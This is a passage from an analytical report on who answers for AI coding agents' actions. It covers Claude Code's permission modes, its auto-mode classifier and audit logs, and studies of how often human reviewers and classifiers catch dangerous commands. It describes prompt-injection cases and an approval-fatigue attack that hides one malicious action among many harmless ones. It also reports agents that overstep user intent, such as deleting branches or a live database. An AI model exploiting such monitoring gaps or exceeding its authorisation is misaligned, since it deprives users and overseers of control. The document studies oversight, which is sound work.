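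But Anthropic picked these customers to promote the product, and the customers had engineers who understood the settings. Magnussen himself said that letting everyone build their own workflows without monitoring would be very dangerous.

The appeal to choice is also weaker when the vendor sets the default. Users who had already picked another default kept it, and anyone can switch back, but people who do nothing now start in auto mode. Anthropic decided for them to remove most of the prompts. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so Anthropic should have to answer for that default, even if each user remains responsible for the task they gave the agent.

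### Whether customers can supervise

Critics reply that vendors are assigning supervision to people who can't do it. McLachlan (2026), in *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company*, promotes Replit to designers and customer-support leads who want to change their company's product themselves. He acknowledges that engineers don't have time to teach everyone how the team writes code. A support lead can judge better than most engineers whether a confusing setting has become clearer, but probably can't tell whether the new code has opened a security hole. If the company has engineers, one of them can check, but someone building an app alone may have nobody to ask and is still responsible for the review under Replit's division of work.

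OpenAI wants an even wider public. Fortune (2026) quotes Sottiaux, who works on its programming agent Codex, saying that coding agents could reach "billions of users" if the company can isolate them properly and make them safe for non-technical people. Most of those users could not inspect the agent's commands, so this condition rightly makes OpenAI responsible for a product that is safe without their inspection.

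In ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, Microsoft's Jared Spataro predicts that every worker will need to think like the chief executive of a start-up run on agents. A chief executive can usually hire, investigate and call in experts, but when the work-software company Asana surveyed 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain in 2025, a third had no idea whom to contact about a problem with AI. Among those who managed agents, six in ten said confidently wrong outputs made their jobs harder.

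Even a skilled customer has trouble inspecting how the product works. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot as a joint product. HubSpot can't anticipate every way a business will use it, and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. They argue that a chain of several companies can leave none of them clearly responsible.

The critics' argument is strongest for individuals and small firms. A company like Gusto has the expertise to supervise an agent and can fairly answer for how well it does so. But when a shop buys a refund agent because it has no spare staff, the contract requires it to review the agent's work without giving it the time or knowledge to do so properly. The shop may never have been able to do the review it promised, but if it misses an error, the vendor can still point to the clause, much as aviation rules let people point to the pilot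 in command of Flight 447.

### Autonomy that hides human work

Some companies have instead claimed more autonomy than their products had. Presto Automation sold drive-through restaurants a voice system that it claimed eliminated the need for human order-taking. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the vast majority of orders had required human intervention. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the regulator imposed no fine.

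Three months later, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. Saniger had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, AI completed effectively none of them, and contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

Publicity for agents that do work can also make them sound less supervised than they are. Anthropic's examples include an Adobe team's agent that builds and verifies web pages, and Nuro's overnight research agents. Both companies' agents work alone for hours, but engineers receive the finished changes for review.

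Hidden human work could make a product safer, since a person may catch what the software would miss, but it also makes responsibility harder to trace. Suppose the refund agent's vendor had quietly employed someone to decide doubtful cases. A person would then have approved the £180, but the shop's log would list only the agent, and the investigator would have no reason to look for anyone else.

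## How products remove approval steps, and how often people let them

Customers usually remove approvals by changing a setting or keeping the vendor's default. In Claude Code, the setting is the permission mode, which determines which actions need a person's approval. The same tool call may wait for a person under one mode, go to a second model under another, and run immediately under a third, and the log doesn't always distinguish between these cases.

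### One deletion under four settings

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of the same code, and programmers keep some on their own computers and share others through a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by name and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have wanted to clean up only the branches on their own computer.

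Claude Code can export a log entry for each decision to allow or refuse a tool call. For this deletion, the entry would depend on the setting:

| Setting | Who or what decides on the deletion | Decision source in the exported log |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user, at an approval prompt | The user's answer: yes, yes permanently, no, or dismissed |
| Manual with a standing allow-rule | A rule that somebody wrote earlier | "config" |
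| Auto mode | A classifier, unless a rule applies first | "config", with the classifier's verdict added since October 2026 |
| Bypassed permissions | Nobody; the command simply runs | "config" |

In Manual mode, a plain "yes" approves only the current command. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves an allow-rule for similar commands, and "Yes, and switch to auto mode" leaves later decisions to the classifier. A user can therefore remove many future approval steps while approving a single command.

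Allow-rules approve commands by their form, not their effect. Git, the program that manages the branches, uses `push` both to upload changes and to delete branches from a server, so a developer who had allowed every `git push` to save time on uploads would have allowed this deletion too. The log would show "config", but Anthropic also uses that label for company policy, a project's shared settings, the current permission mode and tools it considers safe, and the entry doesn't indicate which applied. The investigator would have to find the rule in a settings file and then work out who added it, since it might have been a colleague.

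When permission checks are bypassed, the deletion runs immediately. The first time users start this mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Claude Code saves the acceptance as a setting and doesn't show the dialog again. An organisation can also apply that setting for its staff, so the setting may record acceptance by someone who never saw the dialog. Even a user who saw it accepted responsibility for a whole class of actions without knowing that this deletion would be one of them.

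Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists three more modes. One lets the agent edit files in the project folder without asking, another holds edits until the user approves a plan, and the third blocks any call that would otherwise need the user's approval, which suits unattended runs.

These log entries exist only if the company has set up the export, and they include the text of the command only if the company has also turned on a further option. Without that option, the investigator could learn that a user approved a shell command but would need the session file on the user's computer to find out that the command deleted branches.

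### How auto mode decides

Auto mode applies the user's rules first. It then approves most actions that only read information or edit files in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any program, but narrower rules stay in force. The developer who allowed every `git push` would probably still lose the branches, because the rule would approve the command before it reached the classifier.

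The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removes the tool results because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. A quick first check either allows an action or flags it, and the classifier reasons through flagged actions before deciding.

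It mainly judges whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic wants it to block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the damage irreversible. To clear such a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch to be overwritten. An approval normally covers one action. A user can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by writing "don't push", but Anthropic warns that this instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, which doesn't happen to a written deny rule.

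Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. For these, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. By default, no mode automatically approves any action the user has marked "always ask" or the deletion of critical folders, such as the user's home directory. Depending on the mode, Claude Code either asks a person or refuses. In a terminal in auto mode, Claude Code waits two minutes for an answer to a deletion prompt, then refuses the deletion so that an unattended session can continue. Users who have bypassed permissions can switch off even the deletion prompt, with a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS".

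When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. But in an unattended run with no way to show a prompt, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

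If the classifier allows a deletion it should have stopped, the record can mislead. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. The log then shows an accepted action that followed a user's request, much as it would if the user had agreed to the deletion. But the user asked only for a tidy-up, and the classifier inferred consent using rules that Anthropic wrote and the customer may have adjusted.

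Anthropic has improved these records, but only after changing the product. Its changelog (Anthropic, 2026) shows that exported decisions first included the classifier's verdict and the permission mode on 15 October, two months after auto mode became the default for many customers. On 21 October the company added a separate log event for every tool call that safeguards blocked or flagged, but it removed the event on 27 October. The classifier protects the session file by blocking the agent's attempts to write to it.

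### OpenAI's Codex

Codex gives its users a similar range of choices. Anthropic compares auto mode with Codex's Auto-review mode, and bypassed permissions with Codex's Full Access mode. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), Codex's exported log begins each session with the approval policy and the sandbox mode, which limits what the agent's commands can reach. For each later decision, the log records whether the call was approved, denied or aborted, and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user.

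An investigator could therefore see immediately which policy a session started under. Claude Code's log records the human answer in more detail, separating a single "yes" from a permanent one and a refusal from a dismissed prompt. In April, when Vaughan wrote, the Codex log had no separate category for an automated reviewer. When either product logs "config", an investigator may still need to find the person responsible.

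### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in the week of 23 March 2026, according to a copy of its release notes on jc-aiwiki. It was first a research preview on the Team plan, and users had to turn it on. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced it for the Pro plan.

From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. Enterprise customers still had to choose it, so that their administrators would have time to review the change. About six weeks later, on 28 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. On 22 October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week for Pro, Max and Team customers, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them.

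Claude Code now starts in auto mode for Enterprise customers that have not changed its settings. Sessions still start in Manual for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. Other administrators can also choose Manual as the starting mode, but their staff can switch to auto mode unless the administrator disables it.

On 29 September Anthropic made some unattended runs start in auto mode by default, and on 16 October it changed the default back to Manual, in which Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval and hasn't received it in advance. Someone investigating a deletion from early October would need to know which version of Claude Code was installed.

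Defaults also affect what an investigator can find. An administrator who chooses auto mode leaves an entry in the company's settings, but if the administrator does nothing, the company's sessions still move from Manual to auto without leaving an entry. Claude Code shows each user a notice the first time this happens, but the notice doesn't record that anyone at the company agreed. The investigator may therefore find that nobody there decided to stop approving the agent's commands.

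### How often people let agents act without approval

Many users had removed approvals long before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands. Some of these rules covered a single harmless command, but many covered nearly everything. In the same figures, 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice gives an agent the same freedom. It's unclear whether these percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule, so the share of active users with an almost unlimited rule could be nearly half or about a quarter.

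A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permissions bypassed. Anthropic published these numbers to argue that auto mode would be safer than what people were already doing. The argument is fair for those sessions, since auto mode's classifier added review where there had been none, but it doesn't apply to users who read their permission prompts.

The fullest evidence on how users behave comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published before auto mode existed. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is only one product, and people mostly use it for programming. The public API, through which other companies build agents on Anthropic's models, covered thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but there the researchers could examine only single tool calls. They had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481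 of these.

In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.) The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

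On the API, people were less involved in complex tasks, which are harder to check afterwards. For the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic also suspects that complex tasks come more often from experienced users.

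Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a message that an agent was sorting for a business could look like supervision. On the other hand, Anthropic's customers may have people reviewing the results in systems Anthropic can't see. The 0.8% is reassuring as a proportion, but it still means about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, if Claude classified them correctly. Some may have been simulations, since the researchers often couldn't tell a test from real use.

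These findings cover one company's models, and nearly half the API calls were for software engineering. No other field had more than a few per cent. Agents that sort customer service requests, the group most like the coat-refund agent, were among the more autonomous, while those that retrieved patients' records tended to follow explicit instructions. These results are averages for groups of similar calls, so they can't show how often a shop like Pike's employer requires approval for a payment.

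Records outside programming also have gaps. The logs of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, use the same categories of decision as Claude Code's. But in shared Slack channels, Claude works under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation, and Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the log's user fields to identify who gave it a task. In October, Anthropic added a private card that lets a particular person allow or deny some of Claude's actions there.

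### Whether experienced users watch instead

Anthropic argues that experienced users haven't given up oversight. In its view, new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

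This is partly right. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so users should interrupt the agent more often once the prompts are removed. Software is also unusually easy to test and review before anyone relies on it. If an engineer leaves an agent unattended overnight and reads its code in the morning, the human checkpoint still exists but comes later.

These numbers are weak evidence of whether people watch the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of the agent's work uninterrupted. They may have watched all of it and found nothing wrong, or they may not have been watching. The two trends could also come from different people, if those who kept approving by hand were also the ones who interrupted more. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced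 users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

The reasons for interrupting are also inconclusive. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests attention. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Few of the common reasons resemble stopping a dangerous action just in time.

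Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also takes this as a good sign, and it may be one, since a better agent needs less help. But neither count measures how closely people are watching, because more interruptions can mean closer monitoring and fewer interventions can mean better work by the agent. A direct test would be to plant a dangerous action in a session and count how many users stop it. Anthropic later did this with paid testers for approval prompts, but not for monitoring.

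The study found another checkpoint that depends less on users' attention. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. When Claude asks such a question, it waits for an answer, which shows what the user decided. Auto mode, however, encourages Claude to keep going without clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them, so the oversight that Anthropic measured in February may be weaker under the default it introduced in August.

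### What an interruption records

An interruption shows that a person was present and chose to stop the agent. But investigators mostly look into actions that went ahead, which nobody interrupted. If the agent deleted the branches and the developer never pressed Escape, the log can't show whether the developer watched the deletion and agreed with it, misunderstood it, or was away. With an approval prompt, the log would include an answer about that command.

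Interruptions can still help show that somebody was watching. If the developer had stopped the agent two minutes before the deletion to correct a file name, it would be hard to claim that nobody was there. This puts careful supervisors at an odd disadvantage, because their frequent interruptions are evidence that they were present when a mistake got through, and someone who never looked at the screen leaves no such evidence.

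A company can avoid this by naming in advance the person who will monitor the agent. Suppose the shop had asked Joan Pike to monitor the refund agent instead of approving its payments. She would then be listed on a rota, but she would not have approved the £180 payment. She would be accountable for how she monitored the agent, and the manager who replaced her approval with monitoring would be accountable for any payment that cleared before she could stop it.

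## What human reviewers and automated reviewers catch

If Joan Pike goes back to approving refunds, the shop will have a name in its log for every payment. Whether it also makes fewer wrong payments depends on how often she would refuse one, which her approval rate alone doesn't show. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. Measuring how well people review requires showing them commands they should refuse and counting the refusals.

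### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran such a test before it made auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

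The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Early in a session, testers refused about 17%. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
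| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve every command would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. That is only six more than auto mode stopped alone, and catching those six would have required all 1,053 testers to keep answering prompts. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past auto mode therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which makes a person less useful as a second reviewer.

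### Combining a person with an automated reviewer

The figure of 943 is based on the assumptions that either reviewer can stop a command and that each would make the same decisions as when reviewing alone. A company might instead have the model flag suspicious commands and let a person decide whether to stop them. Going by the testers' answers, that would have stopped 137 commands, fewer than the testers stopped by themselves.

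Real reviewers might answer differently, though. Someone who sees only flagged commands has fewer prompts to read and a reason to read them carefully. But if the model blocks some commands and passes on all the rest, the reviewer may assume the rest are safe.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested one combination of human and automated review on people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached, but people blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

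The prompts in both groups described each action in the same neutral words, so an explicit warning might have worked better. Some participants may also have liked what the agent offered. Most participants let it phone the airport to confirm the flight, for example, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. A user who knowingly accepts an extra like that has made a decision, even though Yan's measure counts it as a failure to block.

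### How far the results apply to real work

Anthropic designed the tester study and sells the product that did well in it. The testers had nothing to lose from a wrong click, whereas a developer about to delete a week of work might check more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few unusually easy or difficult ones could have affected the result.

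The experiment also didn't measure how often either reviewer stopped harmless commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had tested this separately on an earlier version of auto mode, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff.

People did much better in a smaller study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user says that an auditor may receive summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in a conventional approval prompt reveals the problem. With conventional prompts, the volunteers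 approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing a log of the agent's earlier steps with the user's original restriction reduced this to 32.5%. A display that connected those steps to the pending action reduced it to 24.2%, though this last improvement could be due to chance.

Even with the conventional prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They had no other work to do, and every second request they saw was malicious. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 with the best display, which gave them more to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours. The 13.6% therefore describes people who meet one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones while trying to get something else done, rather than a fixed limit on human ability. Those conditions are much closer to how developers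 use these prompts.

Auto mode's score also depends on the kinds of actions it has to catch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, reach or risk of the action was not. Anthropic had also tested auto mode on real cases in which the company's agent had exceeded its instructions, and had hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack it.

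| Test | What auto mode had to stop | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tester study | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's staff sessions (earlier version) | 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened auto mode | Artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues (earlier version) | Actions that went too far on ambiguous tasks | 81% |

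Ji and colleagues found that more than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent took them by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode allows. Among the actions it examined, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. They attribute the difference between these results and Anthropic's to the kind of task. Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

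Almost anyone would see that a command to erase a company's database looks dangerous, but noticing that a deletion goes slightly too far requires knowing what the user wanted, and the user knows that best. Anthropic has called auto mode "arguably a regression" for a person who reviews every action carefully. Some of its 52 test cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action.

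The programmer Simon Willison, responding on his blog the day after Anthropic published the tester study, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running its tests, using a program that actually steals data. He couldn't see how auto mode would stop that, and a person shown the same command would have little reason to refuse it either. He preferred to limit the data and tools an agent can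 reach, because that protects the user even when no reviewer catches the attack.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

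These sessions involved real work with something at stake, which the tester study lacked. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each mode produced a flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with flags on 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would then mean 63 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode. The true numbers may well favour auto mode, but nobody can tell from the published percentages. Auto mode was also opt-in at the time, and people who chose it may have worked differently from those who didn't.

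Using a model to grade sessions could also bias the results toward auto mode. The classifier's usual mistake is to infer too much permission from a request, such as treating "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. A grading model that made the same mistake would record that the user had asked for the harm, and the session would not be counted. People sometimes misread consent too, but in other ways, so they would be better placed to check a sample of the grades.

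### Rejecting plans and rejecting commands

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to perform an action but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people look more closely at plans. They probably do, but programmers may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and changing course is easy before the work has begun.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers put considerable effort into plans, partly to avoid repairs later. They broke jobs into small pieces, questioned the agent's design, and sometimes wrote the difficult code themselves to show what they wanted. Most never looked closely at what the agent was doing while it ran. When they reviewed the finished work, several treated the plan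 as a reliable account of how the agent had done it.

That shortcut fails whenever the agent departs from a good plan or, as with the coat, follows it using a wrong fact. Checking plans is therefore a poor substitute for checking actions if the aim is to prevent harm, but it may be better evidence of who decided. When people refuse two plans in five, approval of a plan probably means that the user wanted that approach, whereas approval of a command may mean only that the user wanted to get on with the work.

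### Approval fatigue and automation bias

The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study looks like approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as prompts accumulate. But some of the fall could have another cause, because people who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Unless the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, the late group may have contained more people who never read the prompts. More importantly, the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, so fatigue that built up later can't explain most of their mistakes.

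Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer because hospital software constantly warns staff about drugs and doses. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. The first is overload, where people have too much work or too much trouble telling useful alerts from useless ones. The second is repetition, where people stop reacting to an alert because they have seen it so often. Pike might therefore miss a bad refund on a busy afternoon, or on a quiet one because the prompt looks the same as yesterday's. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of this research, describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses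 who got fewer than ten. The study relied on the nurses' own reports, so it can't prove that the alerts were the cause.

Developers may also be in the habit of approving prompts after months of harmless ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If so, a long record of approvals is weak evidence that the user wanted the agent to take those actions.

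Some prompts don't give even an alert reader enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

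Automation bias, a different problem, is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests despite evidence against it, and it can affect someone who is rested and trying hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. A reviewer like this would sincerely tell an investigator that the work had been checked.

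More information doesn't necessarily correct reviewers' false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when reviewing long records of an agent's steps. According to Hossain and colleagues, a redesigned record from that research helped people find errors faster but also gave them more false confidence.

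### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Long before there were AI agents, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers give the routine work to the machine and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Those conditions require more skill than the routine work did, but the operator no longer gets the daily practice that maintained that skill. The two junior pilots of Flight 447 were in this position when the autopilot disconnected.

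A later commentary on the paper, *Ironies of automation* (2020), quotes Bainbridge's point that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens. A more reliable agent is harder to monitor, because the reviewer sees fewer mistakes and has less reason to expect another.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People using an agent are trying to finish a task and supervise the agent at the same time. They have to track its plan, tools and intermediate results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them, so they take shortcuts. They also get less practice at the work as they hand over more of it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had to spend quite some time working out how an agent's code worked just to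 change a font size.

Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could affect the agents, because developers train and evaluate models partly on how users respond. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later reviewers would find it even harder to notice what a summary leaves out. For example, a prompt that describes the coat as delivered 12 days ago is easy to approve, and would count as a success until someone checked the older date.

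They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, since people seldom study explanations in depth and a wrong explanation can mislead them. They reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because different users want conflicting things.

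Mitchell and colleagues make a convincing case about reviewers' attention but a less complete one about lasting damage to their skills. Much of their evidence for declining skills comes from other uses of AI, including essay writing, or from people's own accounts of how they feel. A stronger test would follow the same reviewers for a year and compare how many planted errors they caught at the beginning and at the end. Mitchell and colleagues want better support for human reviewers, whereas Anthropic used similar concerns about attention to justify removing most approval prompts. Both could be right about different actions, since a company can automate the review of routine commands and focus on helping people review the few that remain.

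### How asking for more approvals can reduce safety

If attention runs out, each unnecessary prompt makes a necessary one less effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this. A program gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score, lets those below a threshold run, and sends the rest to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

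r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review. It is 60% at the 45th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onward.

Raising the threshold lets more dangerous actions run without review, and lowering it tires the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while reviewing every action let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% of actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% for reviewing every action.

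An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the system sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

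Turan states that the result follows from an assumption about fatigue, not from measurements of people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early on, so they would have missed most of the dangerous commands even if a system had kept them fresh. Showing people fewer prompts won't help much unless they review well when they aren't tired.

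Fewer prompts may not make people stricter, either. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it or choose to be asked each time. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed everything. The comparison is imperfect, because people who had forbidden a kind of action never saw those prompts, and an 11-minute session is probably too short for much fatigue. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already made the risky decisions.

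### Who answers for a missed command

If the commands in the tester study had been real, manual approval would have let 910 of them run, and auto mode would have let 116 run. Somebody whose data was at risk should prefer auto mode, even though it would have run those commands without anyone's agreement, while manual approval would have recorded who agreed to each one.

The 910 names would also be less useful than they seem. When 86% of reviewers make the same mistake, an investigator should examine the prompt and the workload before blaming any one of them. The investigator could still ask each person whether they had read the command and what they expected it to do, and some of the answers might reveal carelessness that deserves blame. The classifier can produce a reason for its verdict, which may help an engineer repair it, but it can't be answerable for the decision because it can't owe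 anyone an explanation or bear the consequences of being wrong.

Responsibility for the 116 would have to rest with people who made earlier choices, such as the developer that set the classifier's rules and the company that relied on it. Published error rates make those choices easier to judge. A company that adopts a reviewer known to miss 11% of clearly dangerous commands can't say it had no idea this might happen. It can argue that the alternative was worse, and on Anthropic's figures that would often be a good justification.

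An automated reviewer that compares every delivery date on an order would probably have saved the shop £180. If the shop replaced Pike with one and it later approved a different bad refund, the manager who chose it would have to explain that choice, including whether anyone had checked how often it fails.

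## How oversight gaps arose in three deployments

In Anthropic's tester study, every dangerous command reached a person who could refuse it, but an agent in a real deployment can do serious damage before anyone knows about the command. Between December 2025 and April 2026, an agent at Amazon reportedly deleted part of a live system, an agent at a small software company deleted the database its customers relied on, and an agent with an anonymous owner published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Each deployment lacked a checkpoint for a different reason, so different people have to explain why it was missing.

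### Amazon's Kiro

Kiro is a programming agent that Amazon sells and uses internally. Amazon launched it in July 2025 and set a target of 80% weekly use among its employees, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

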